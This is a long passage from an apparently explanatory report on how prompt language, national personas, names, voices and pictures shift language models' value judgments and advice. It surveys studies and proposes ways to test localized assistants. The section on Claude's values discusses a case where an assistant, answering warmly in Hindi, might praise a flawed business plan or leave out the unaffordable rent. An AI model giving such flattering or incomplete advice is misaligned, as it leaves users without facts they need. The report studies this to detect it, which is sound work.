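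- the local language, with "reply from the perspective of a Brazilian person" (or an Egyptian one, and so on)
- English, with the same request for a Brazilian or Egyptian view

The version that varies only the language doesn't name a country, but it includes an instruction to answer as a human being, so it isn't quite the default position.

Changing the prompt language changed the answers about as much as naming the country did. On the WVS questions, the standard deviation between the eleven countries' averages was 16% of the mean when only the language changed and 18% when English prompts named the country, compared with 21% among the real populations. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because repeated runs of one prompt varied by about 10%, or roughly 3% when averaged over 12 runs. Translation could still explain some of the variation, because each question had only one wording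 in each language.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also tested whether the answers moved towards the country's own, using two kinds of correlation. The first measures, for a single question, whether the models' answers are higher for countries where people's answers are higher. The second measures, for a single country and across 23 WVS questions, whether the models prompted for that country rank highly the things its people rank highly.

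| Average correlation with people | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One WVS question, across countries | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| One VSM dimension, across countries | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| One country, across 23 WVS questions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Using the local language alone did worst on every measure. Adding it to an explicit request made no real difference to a country's overall profile (0.57 against 0.55) and made the match across countries worse. The models seem to have learned things about Brazil or Egypt that mostly don't affect their answers unless the prompt names the country, even when it is written in Portuguese or Arabic.

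The 0.47 in the bottom row also overstates the effect of language. It averages 0.84 for the Netherlands and 0.82 for the United States with 0.26 for Egypt, 0.25 for India and 0.23 for Russia, and the models would have matched the Dutch quite well in any language. A fairer measure is how much better prompts in a country's own language matched its people than prompts in the other ten languages did. That gain averaged 0.08, but for Russia it was -0.10, meaning that prompts in Russian matched Russians less well than the others did. Naming the country raised the average gain to 0.16, in either language.

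Even then, the models' answers remained closest to those of people in a few rich countries. When asked in English to reply as an Indian person, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.20 with Indians'. All ten models, including the two Chinese ones, best matched Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

Religion was one of the few subjects on which changing only the language reproduced the difference between countries well. On a scale from 1 (very important in my life) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 1.9 in Arabic and 3.4 in Chinese, while people averaged 1.0 in Egypt and 3.3 in China. But a model that has to answer as a human being, in Arabic, will naturally answer as an Arabic speaker would, so this looks more like imitation prompted by the language than a judgment about religion's worth.

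 DeepSeek-V3 didn't even follow the pattern, and rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.5) than in Chinese (3.0).

Even when the models' answers moved in a country's direction, they often stayed far from its actual position. The question about casual sex had the highest average correlation of any WVS question when only the language changed (0.62). Yet across all the prompts for China, the models rated casual sex 5.5 out of 10 for how justifiable it is, while Chinese respondents rated it 1.5. On homosexuality, the models averaged 8.7 and people in the countries surveyed averaged 4.6.

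Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, reached a similar result with one model, GPT-4o-mini, and many more countries. They asked it each moral question ten times in each of the languages that the WVS and its European counterpart had used in each country. The answers varied by language but fitted English-speaking and Western European populations best. Its answers condemned tax cheating and bribery almost uniformly in every language, but its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's answers do.

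### Some questions move and others don't

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tests whether a model behaves like a polyglot, one person who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of people who each speak one language and have their own opinions. It uses questions from the European Values Study that human translators had already put into eight European languages, including Czech and Spanish.

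Their experiment includes the control that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's lacks. For every question, they tried all 120 orders of the five answers, two kinds of symbol for labelling them and three ways of ending the prompt. Across eight languages, this makes 5,760 versions of each question. They gave 10 questions to more than 30 open models, then gave 14 more questions to the seven most consistent models.

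To compare the effect of language with the effect of order, they used entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is:

H(R) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of versions in which the model picks answer k. It is 0 if the model always picks the same answer and 2.32 if it spreads its picks evenly over five. The *mutual information* between answer and language,

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

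is the amount by which the entropy falls, on average, once the language is known. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model, the entropy was 1.49. Language accounted for 0.187 of it, or 13%, and the order of the answers for 0.211, or 14%. For the largest Qwen model, the shares were 19% and 16%. On average, then, switching from French to Czech affected the answers about as much as shuffling the options did.

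The average does not show how sharply the questions differed. On some, a model gave nearly the same answer in all 5,760 versions, and on others its answer clearly depended on the language. Labat and colleagues found language-specific answers in every consistent model that had gone through assistant training, but only on certain questions. They suspect that this training may set a model's answers on some subjects but not others. So a company that finds no language effect in an assistant's answers about gender equality has learned little about whether language affects its answers about elderly parents.

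Differences in the questions asked may help explain why earlier studies seem to contradict one another. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) reported that a model could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English, while Moore and colleagues found large models relatively consistent across translations.

Language clearly matters when models write about politics. Lim and Röttger took 60 issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and had four models write about them in English and Chinese. The tasks were ordinary, such as a letter to a boss, a report outline or the plot of a novel. On issues about China, the share of texts containing only praise rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 6% to 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

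Part of this rise isn't specific to China, since GPT-4o-mini also praised the United States more in Chinese (from 10% to 19%). It may just write more warmly in that language. But general warmth can't explain why DeepSeek's texts on American issues became more critical, with the share that leaned against or outright opposed the American side rising from 19% to 30%.

Across all 60 issues, changing the language shifted the distribution of stances slightly more than switching from an American to a Chinese model, with average Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.066 and 0.056. On American issues, the model's origin tended to matter more. A government that pays for a domestic model because it dislikes a foreign model's politics should therefore test both in its own language, since the difference between them may be larger or smaller there than in English.

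### Two tests that seem to disagree

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (October 2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper examined how much these effects matter to an ordinary user. Piper had human translators put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Some came directly from the World Values Survey, and others were requests for advice. Piper gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp three times in each language, including English.

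The answers were nearly uniform, and liberal. In every language the models rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. They told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault, and advised a parent who didn't "believe in" a son's being gay to listen and reconsider. The clearest exception was DeepSeek's response to a user who planned to go to a protest. In English it helped the user reassure a worried sister, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT did not do this in Chinese, so the language can't be the only cause.

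When Piper asked which qualities were most important to teach children, ChatGPT also put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese. Piper took this contrast as a warning against reading culture into random variation, which is sensible with three runs per language.

An informal test in March 2026 seems to show that the language of a prompt can change a model's judgments. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored a list of topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general.

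The difference in scoring could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives homosexuality 80 points out of 100 in English and 65 in Arabic (invented numbers). That is a large shift, but if the model had to agree or disagree with equal treatment, it would agree both times. Piper's method mostly shows which side a model takes, while the March test shows how strongly. The two tests agree on gender equality, where their subjects overlap most clearly. Scores for it hardly changed between languages in the March test either.

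The phrase "for society" also doesn't specify which society, so a model that reads it in Arabic may think of an Arab society and estimate how people there see the topic. A parent who asks what to say to a gay son leaves less room for that. We can't predict from the March scores that the parent would get harsher advice in Arabic, because nobody asked the newer models for advice.

The use of newer models doesn't obviously explain the difference. The two larger models in the March test varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, though the gap wasn't statistically significant. Neither test used several wordings per language, so an unlucky Arabic translation could have pushed all four models in the same direction.

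### Where a language effect could come from

The usual explanation for differences between languages is uneven training data. Languages differ in both the amount and the kind of text available. One could have many news reports but few letters between friends. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that three families of models had internal representations of seven human values in 16 languages, and links differences between the languages to their unequal resources.

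The amount of data can't be the only explanation. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested eleven languages, and Meta had officially tuned its Llama model for only four of them: English, German, Hindi and Portuguese. Yet Llama matched the Dutch and the Japanese much better than it matched Indians and Brazilians.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that gets better at a language also gets closer to the views of the people who speak it. Models were asked in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese to imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic, with no country named, and the share in favour was compared with real surveys. Danish and Dutch are good test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. A model's answers in Danish should be closer to Danish views if its values come from the text it first learned from, but should stay closer to American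 views if they come from later training, which is mostly in English.

Models with better language skills did not consistently match the local population better. They did among Google's Gemma models, but among OpenAI's models the relationship was negative or insignificant outside English. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted its match with people better than its language skills did. Asking a model to imagine a survey also tests how well it predicts other people's views, so the results are weak evidence of what advice it would give. Still, a company can't treat a model's fluency in Danish as evidence that it shares Danish values.

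Piper suggests a reason why language might matter less than expected. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the chat window Piper saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 think in English and then answer in the language of the question. If a model forms its judgment in English, its answers should be much the same in every language.

The idea is plausible but can't explain all of Piper's results, because GPT-4o's answers were also nearly uniform and it doesn't write out its reasoning first. Something similar might happen inside a model without written reasoning. Labat and colleagues cite research on factual questions in which models appeared to work with ideas common to all languages and translate them only near the end, though other researchers think the languages share much less. English reasoning also doesn't guarantee uniform answers, because the user's Arabic message is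 still part of the model's input and its language may affect the answer.

An easy, direct test would be to ask the same questions in Arabic and in English, each with reasoning switched off, with reasoning in English and with reasoning in Arabic. If Piper is right, the answers to the Arabic and English questions should differ least when the model reasons in English for both. Whatever the result, a company should test its assistant with the reasoning settings its users will have.

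### Warmth, rigor and a business plan

All these experiments use questions that researchers wrote or borrowed, but Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses real conversations. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had given its assistant, Claude, a subjective task. It sampled equally across three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

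Anthropic started from 3,307 values that it had found in Claude's answers in earlier work and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then read each conversation and marked every one of the 339 as present or absent. A statistical technique looked for values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

- deference to what the user wants, against caution about harm
- warmth, against rigor
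- depth, against brevity
- candor about uncertainty, against polished execution

Hindi speakers may ask for different things than Russian speakers do, so Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Differences between languages remained, and the largest were in whether Claude favored warmth or rigor. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

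These are averages over conversations that vary widely. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic's comparison of models gives a sense of scale. Opus 4.7 was 0.38 standard deviations more cautious than Sonnet 4.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet only about 60% of the time.

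The controls have limits too. Two conversations can match on task, topic and user values even though one is about a sound business plan and the other is about a hopeless one. Claude also did the labelling, so if it tends to read polite Hindi phrases as warmth, that would show up as a difference in its answers. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and that the data in some languages may contain too much of one kind of writing, such as professional prose.

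Warmth and rigor also may not be values in the sense that matters here. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Suppose the plan is for a bakery whose rent would take half its income. In Russian, Claude might say that the rent makes the plan unworkable. In Hindi, it might praise the recipes and the owner's energy before suggesting a cheaper shop. If Claude advises against signing the lease in both languages, only the framing differs, and many Hindi speakers may prefer the gentler version.

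If the Hindi answer encourages the owner to sign, the stance has changed. In an intermediate case, the Hindi answer makes the same recommendation but leaves out the rent. The owner then lacks a fact that the Russian speaker has, and Indian manners don't change whether the owner can afford the rent. Anthropic's description of the two ends of the axis mixes these cases. Polite language and humor are etiquette, but correcting details and asking for evidence can change what a person learns about the plan. Affirming someone's ideas could be either.

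The axis scores can't separate them, because a conversation can score high on warmth with or without the warning about the rent. A tester could separate them by giving Claude the same flawed plan many times in each language and counting how often it mentions each flaw and how often it advises going ahead.

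## Testing whether a national persona changes the judgments

Once a company knows how its assistant answers in Korean, it can add a Korean persona and ask the same questions again. The result will depend on how the company words the persona. Researchers have used several kinds of instruction to refer to a country in a prompt, and a finding about one kind often doesn't hold for another.

### Three requests that sound alike

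Suppose the question is whether a grown child should put a parent's wishes before a career. A tester can bring South Korea into it in at least three ways:

- a persona: "Answer as if you are from South Korea."
- the user's country: "I am from South Korea."
- a prediction: "How do you think someone from South Korea would answer?"

The assistant plays a part when given the persona and answers a question about Koreans when asked for the prediction. A user who mentions being from South Korea hasn't asked for Korean values, and may have left the country to get away from views on parents that are common there.

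Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper from July, compared these three requests. They put 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to four models for 13 countries, in seven languages. As a control, they also asked each question in the local language without naming a country. They scored each answer by how much closer it came to the country's survey results than the model's plain English answer:

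gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where B is the plain English answer, R is the answer to the new prompt, H is the spread of answers among people in the country, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A negative gain means that the prompt moved the model away from the country.

| Average gain | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
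| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction matched the survey best for three of the four models and tied with the persona for Claude. Even the largest gains were modest. GPT-5.4's answers started 0.343 away from the countries' answers, and prediction closed about a fifth of that gap.

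Part of that gap is unavoidable because a single answer can't match a spread of opinion, and the 21,008 answers work out to one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, the best possible answer, "agree", is still 0.4 away. The score therefore measures how well a model finds the typical answer and can't show whether it has learned that 40% disagree.

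Predictions helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions were worse than its plain English answers. The models did well on religion, where countries differ in ways that many people could guess, but badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages, and none predicted better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model Jais moved away from the survey answers when it had to predict them (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 on the same countries. A regional model can therefore be worse than a foreign one at predicting its region's opinions. The comparison doesn't show that regional training is useless, because Jais has only 8 billion weights, against Qwen's 235 billion.

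### Why a good prediction is not an adapted judgment

Asking for a prediction turns a value judgment into a question of fact. People can argue about whether a child owes obedience to a parent, but the share of Jordanians who think so can be looked up in the survey's tables. A pollster in Oslo could memorize those tables and still give advice based on Norwegian values.

An assistant can likewise know that 70% of people in the woman's country would tell her to turn down the hospital job, and still tell her to take it. That knowledge could help her, for instance if the assistant warned her that her relatives will probably object. But a company that reports better predictions as "alignment with local values" has shown only that its model is well informed. To find out whether the model's judgment has changed, the company has to ask it whether the woman should take the job, in a new conversation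 that doesn't mention the country.

A persona draws on the same knowledge as a prediction, but three of the four models apparently used less of it when playing a persona, for reasons that aren't clear. The prompts' wording may have understated the difference, because every prompt, including the request for a prediction, ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to "your view" if unsure.

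A persona also doesn't reliably help a model recall what it knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on questions about the culture of Nigeria's Igbo people, with and without ten demographic personas. No persona improved every model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 percentage points with a persona, and GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5, though many of its responses were empty.

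### Cultural prompts before 2025

Most earlier research used personas. The best-known example is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao, Viberg and colleagues, who later extended it to models from 2024. They asked five of OpenAI's models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, in English. Then they asked again, telling the model to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. They did this for 107 countries and territories, with ten wordings for all but the oldest model.

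The persona brought GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to 71–81% of the countries on the map. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Cultural prompts became the standard remedy because a single sentence produced such large improvements.

But for the other countries the persona didn't help, and for some it made the match much worse. Without a persona, GPT-4o was only 0.20 from Finland, so almost any movement would have increased the distance. When told to be Finnish, it was 2.43 away, as far as it was from the average country without a persona. The results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar.

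*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same partial correction in models with downloadable weights. It also used software to search for better prompts, which often improved the average across countries further. Results for some countries were still poor, so a company localizing for one country can't rely on that average.

### GPT-5 plays a Japanese person

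In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) ran a similar test on eight models with the Values Survey Module (VSM), Hofstede's questionnaire. For Japan, the system prompt was "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." The comparison prompt left out "from Japan". Each model completed the survey 50 times with each prompt, at the highest temperature setting so that its answers would vary.

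They then added up the gaps between the model's scores and the country's published scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. This table gives the rounded scores behind two of their results.

| | Japan (published) | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5 as Japanese | DeepSeek-V3.1, no country | DeepSeek-V3.1 as Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | 14 | 84 | 40 | 47 |
| Individualism | 46 | 78 | −4 | 104 | 49 |
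| Masculinity | 95 | 68 | 22 | 43 | 70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 30 | 81 | 44 | 85 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | 37 | 52 | 39 | 56 |
| Indulgence | 42 | 84 | −11 | 73 | 17 |
| Total distance from Japan | – | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| Total distance from the US | – | 87 | 318 | 52 | 178 |

GPT-5 left America without arriving in Japan. Its distance from the United States more than tripled, while its distance from Japan hardly changed.

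GPT-5 moved toward Japan's scores on five of the six dimensions but overshot them on three. Compared with Hofstede's scores for people in Japan, its Japanese persona cares far less about individual freedom and enjoyment and far more about hierarchy. It moved the wrong way only on masculinity. DeepSeek-V3.1 moved toward Japan's scores on all six dimensions and ended close to them on most.

These distances have a technical flaw. Asseri and Asseri (2026) explain in *Calibrated to Whom?* that each VSM score includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and that the constants behind the published country scores aren't available. Luther and Brown set theirs so that the middle of the models' range was 50, and other constants would have changed every distance in the table.

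A fairer test compares each model's Japanese persona with its American one, because subtracting one score from the other removes the constant. Japan's published score for individualism is 45 points below the American score. The gap between the personas was 55 points for DeepSeek and 92 for GPT-5. For indulgence, the published gap is 26 points, compared with 62 for DeepSeek and 102 for GPT-5. Errors across all six dimensions total 100 points for DeepSeek and 308 for GPT-5. A model that ignored the instruction and gave identical answers in both roles would have a total error of 227, which is lower than GPT-5's.

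The questionnaire is still a weak instrument. On 10 of its 24 questions, the models' average answers barely differed between countries, so each dimension depends mostly on one or two questions. Luther and Brown also reworded some questions to ask about other people, such as "Is the average person happy?" A model that answers this as a Japanese person is playing a role but also partly making a prediction.

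Across the six countries tested, the persona reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but when told to be French, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. In Luther and Brown's *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which used the same questionnaire in English and Chinese, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models never came close to China's scores, whatever the language or persona. GPT-4.1 came closest, when asked in Chinese with no persona.

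### A model that writes nothing

JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a description and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. Since it doesn't write, it is a useful test of whether models exaggerate because they are good at writing characters.

Asseri and Asseri gave JEV the 24 VSM questions with 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched in pairs such as a young woman from Saudi Arabia and a young woman from the United States. They also asked the questions without a persona. They used two languages, eight ways of setting up the request and 30 repetitions, which produced 288,000 answers. JEV gave nearly the same probabilities each time a request was repeated, so the real evidence is the 12 pairs rather than the total number of answers.

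Let d be the list of six average differences between JEV's Saudi and American personas, and h the same differences in Hofstede's published scores. The audit reports two numbers:

share = (d · h) / |h|²  and  discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|.

The share measures how much of the published difference the model reproduced. The discrepancy also includes any movement in other directions, which the share leaves out. A model that did not distinguish between Saudis and Americans would have a share of 0% and a discrepancy of 100%.

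In English, JEV had a share of 87% and a discrepancy of 62%. It made Saudis less individualist and more accepting of hierarchy than Americans, in line with the published scores. But it also made them 43 points less indulgent, compared with 16 in the published scores, and 33 points lower on long-term orientation, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one. In Arabic, all the differences shrank, including the mistaken ones, and the share fell to 62% while the discrepancy hardly changed (60%).

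JEV's default position was closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones in 15 of the 16 combinations of set-up and language, though it was not close to either. Prediction again did better than role-play. Asking which answer a certain person would choose, instead of starting with "Imagine you are" that person, reduced the discrepancy from 68% to 58% in English and from 74% to 71% in Arabic.

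So a model can exaggerate national differences even when it writes nothing in character. The most likely source of the exaggeration is what the model learned about Saudis and Americans in training, but the result comes from one version of one model, and its training isn't public.

### Stereotypes and missing minorities

Stereotypes exaggerate both the differences between two countries and the similarities among people within each one. Gemini did the latter when it used a clay pot in 17 of 20 Indian metaphors for death.

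The Penn State report *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes how researchers asked more than 1,500 AI personas, created with GPT-4o and other models of its generation, to describe themselves and their lives, and put similar questions to 141 real people. A persona of a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but people mostly talked about topics such as work, parenting, volunteering and their health. Each detail in the persona's answer was plausible, but together they made a stereotype. This example concerns race in America, but a Korean persona that brings up kimchi, exam pressure and respect for elders in every conversation would have the same fault.

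*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) looked at whose answers such personas get wrong. The personas scored highest, about 0.75, for people with common patterns of answers on questions where most people agree. The score fell as opinion became more varied and as the person's answers became rarer. In all nine subject areas, the personas also failed almost completely to reproduce the clusters of like-minded people in the real data.

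Some of the uniformity comes from the prompts. Tao's prompts and those of Luther and Brown asked for an "average" person, who has no minority opinions. A company could instead give its personas ages and genders, but in the JEV audit, adding both reduced the share of the Saudi–American difference from 96% to 85% in English and from 81% to 57% in Arabic. Age then mattered nearly as much as nationality. Elderly Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, compared with a gap of 74 between Saudi and American personas in English. Asseri and Asseri call these shifts stereotyped, which is plausible, but they had no scores for real Saudis by age or gender to compare with.

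*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas defined by their values predicted survey answers more accurately than personas defined by traits such as age, education and nationality. Once the values were in the prompt, adding the nationality helped only a little. A company that writes "puts family duty before career" into a persona also knows which value it has asked for, whereas with "is Korean" the persona's values depend on what the model associates with Koreans.

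### Names, voices and clothes

A company might name its assistant Ji-woo without ever stating that it is Korean. Whether a name alone changes the answers is a separate question, and most of the evidence is about the user's name rather than the assistant's.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions, including requests for medical and legal advice and descriptions of quarrels, for which the model had to judge whether the user was at fault. They signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. A name in the system prompt led to significant differences between groups in only 1 of 24 comparisons, while stating the trait outright in the user's message did so in 20 of 24. The researchers suggest that a model takes such a statement as a sign that the user wants an answer tailored to that trait.

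The names came from voter records in North Carolina and signalled American groups, so a Korean or Nigerian name might have a stronger effect. But *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that four models' scores for transcripts of Indian job interviews didn't change significantly when researchers added names that suggest a region or caste.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) tested names given to the model's own persona. Names such as Darnell Pierre often produced portrayals closer to Black people's own than the label "Black person" did, though still not very close. A name may therefore lead to less caricature than a nationality does. However, the paper tested portrayals of a group, so it doesn't show whether a model called Ji-woo would give different advice about parents.

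Studies of voice are similarly limited because they vary the user's voice, not the assistant's. Some newer models take in speech directly, so they can respond to an accent as well as the words. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a speaker's accent and gender changed the biases of one such model, LLaMA-Omni, but had almost no effect on another, Qwen2-Audio. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that three models were equally polite to speakers with different accents but gave some speakers vaguer advice, though the difference in vagueness wasn't statistically significant. There may be few such results because most tests of bias in speech models are adapted from written tests and vary the words, as *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) notes.

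Pictures can affect a model's answers only if the model receives them. *Beyond Words* (Yadav, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the country's name in WVS questions with pictures of its food, clothing, landmarks and so on. The pictures worked about as well as the names. For the middle-sized of three models, the match with Nigeria rose from 0.65 to 0.68 and the match with France fell from 0.73 to 0.72. But the prompt also told the model to guess where the picture came from, so the model may have identified the country and answered as if it had been given the name. The results don't separate the effect of clothing from that of other objects.

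Other studies show models a person and ask about that person. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models pictures of the same people in different settings and asked what values those people held. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, associated people in a church more with care, and people in a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine more with loyalty and sanctity. For nationality, though, the words in the prompt mattered more than the picture.

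Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, came closest to testing dress. They made 500 artificial faces, changed one feature of each at a time, and had six models choose between pairs of words such as "honest" and "fraudulent". Clothing affected the models' choices most. But across all the features, the changes mainly affected how stylish or wealthy the person seemed, and hardly affected how honest, loyal or trustworthy they seemed. The clothes included business suits and streetwear but not national dress, and none of the people shown represented the assistant.

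No study appears to have tested whether putting an assistant's avatar in national dress changes its answers. An avatar could well end up in such clothes by accident, since image generators add them unprompted. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that two generators put 28.4% of people in traditional attire when asked to show 206 nationalities doing everyday things, sometimes in clothes unsuited to the activity.

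A test would take little effort. *A Thousand Words or An Image* (2025) describes how to give a model a persona as a picture, as text or as both. A tester could show the model one face in a hanbok and the same face in a plain shirt, tell it each time that this is how it appears to users, and then ask what the woman should do about the hospital job. Neither prompt should mention Korea. The plain shirt would be the control, and a third version with no picture would show whether having a face makes any difference.

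## Separating wording from substance in advice

Most tests of languages and personas use survey questions, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, because the answers are easy to count. But few users ask an assistant such questions. They describe a marriage and ask what to do, and the assistant replies with several paragraphs that mix a recommendation with sympathy, caveats and practical tips. Someone has to read the replies to find out whether a Korean persona changes the recommendation.

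### Why a questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire would be enough to measure a model's values if it predicted the model's replies to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They used 104 real queries, some from the American advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. A study of 681 people had already linked many of the replies to basic values such as benevolence and tradition.

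For each model, the researchers calculated how likely it was to write each reply and used those probabilities to rank ten values. Two versions of a values questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaire rankings and the reply rankings was only about 0.3.

One likely reason is that models can identify what a questionnaire measures. When asked which value an item was about, they did well on the questionnaires (average F1 scores of about 0.7) and very badly on the queries and replies (0.09). A model that identifies a question as being about tolerance can give the approved answer, but a message from a user who is annoyed with a flatmate contains no such cue.

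The results for personas matter most for localization. Song and colleagues gave the models personas, such as someone over 80 or someone right-wing. The models' questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the same direction as the real differences between such groups in Europe, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The personas also changed which replies the models preferred, but those changes had almost no relation to the real differences, with a similarity of −0.03.

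None of these personas was based on nationality, and the replies were written in advance, so the study can't show how a Korean persona would affect open-ended advice. But it does show that a persona that works on a questionnaire can fail in conversation. GPT-4o's large shift towards Jordan on the Inglehart–Welzel map is therefore poor evidence about the advice it would give a Jordanian.

### How to code advice twice

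The tester gives the default assistant, the localized assistant and a placebo the same dilemmas with the same facts, presenting each dilemma several times. Raters then code every reply twice, once for stance and once for framing.

For the woman with the hospital offer, the stance scale might run from 1, "clearly tells her to go", to 5, "clearly tells her to stay". Replies that make no recommendation, including those that leave the decision to her, need a separate code, because a 3 should mean that the assistant proposes something in between, such as asking the hospital to wait. Raters should also note any important fact that a reply leaves out, like the rent in the bakery example.

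Framing covers how directly the reply states its recommendation, how formal it is, how much attention it gives to feelings and which consideration comes first. Different people should code the framing and the recommendation, because a rater who has just marked a reply as very respectful towards the father may well read its recommendation as more favourable to him than it is.

The raters shouldn't know which assistant wrote which reply. The tester should shuffle the replies and replace revealing phrases, such as "here in Korea", with neutral words. Replies in several languages are harder to disguise. A careful translation into one language usually preserves stance but may lose framing, since English has no equivalent of the Korean verb endings that mark respect. Native speakers should therefore code the framing in the original, and they needn't be told whether the assistant had a persona.

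Two raters should code at least a sample of the same replies, to show that the codes don't depend on who is reading. Simple agreement can look better than it is when one code is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of replies on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater marks 80% of replies as "go" and 20% as "stay", and they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. For a scale with several steps, a weighted version treats a near miss as partial agreement.

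### One pair of answers

Even with good instructions, it can be hard to separate wording from substance. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) print two answers from GPT-5.5 to someone whose boyfriend says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback. The model wrote the first in Korean, then translated it into English. It wrote the second in English, with a prompt that called the model a native Korean speaker.

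Both answers give the user words to say to the boyfriend. In the first, the user says the problem is the effect of his action, not his intention, and hopes he will hear this as an attempt to improve the relationship. In the second, the user makes the same point, then asks him to take responsibility and warns that they are "not solving anything" if he keeps talking about his intentions.

A rater who only records whether the assistant advises raising the matter would give both answers the same code. But the advice differs in substance. In the first answer, the assistant tells the user to be gentle with the boyfriend, which is different from using a gentle tone with the user. Someone who follows the second answer will have a harsher conversation.

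How an assistant speaks to the user is framing, but how it tells the user to treat others is part of the advice. The stance sheet for this dilemma therefore needs a second line for how firmly to confront him, since the two answers differ on that. The distinction matters a great deal for localization because much of what people call etiquette concerns how to treat a parent or a boss. An assistant can be polite to a worker while recommending something rude, such as contradicting the boss in a meeting.

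Won and Hu also asked the model to choose the best of three kinds of action. It chose "redirection", which includes reframing an issue or seeking mediation, when it worked in Korean, and "confrontation" when it used the persona. But they define confrontation as "directly addressing the issue with the other person", and both scripts do that. The model's answer to a separate multiple-choice question may not match the stance of the advice a user would read.

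### Naming the user's country to Claude

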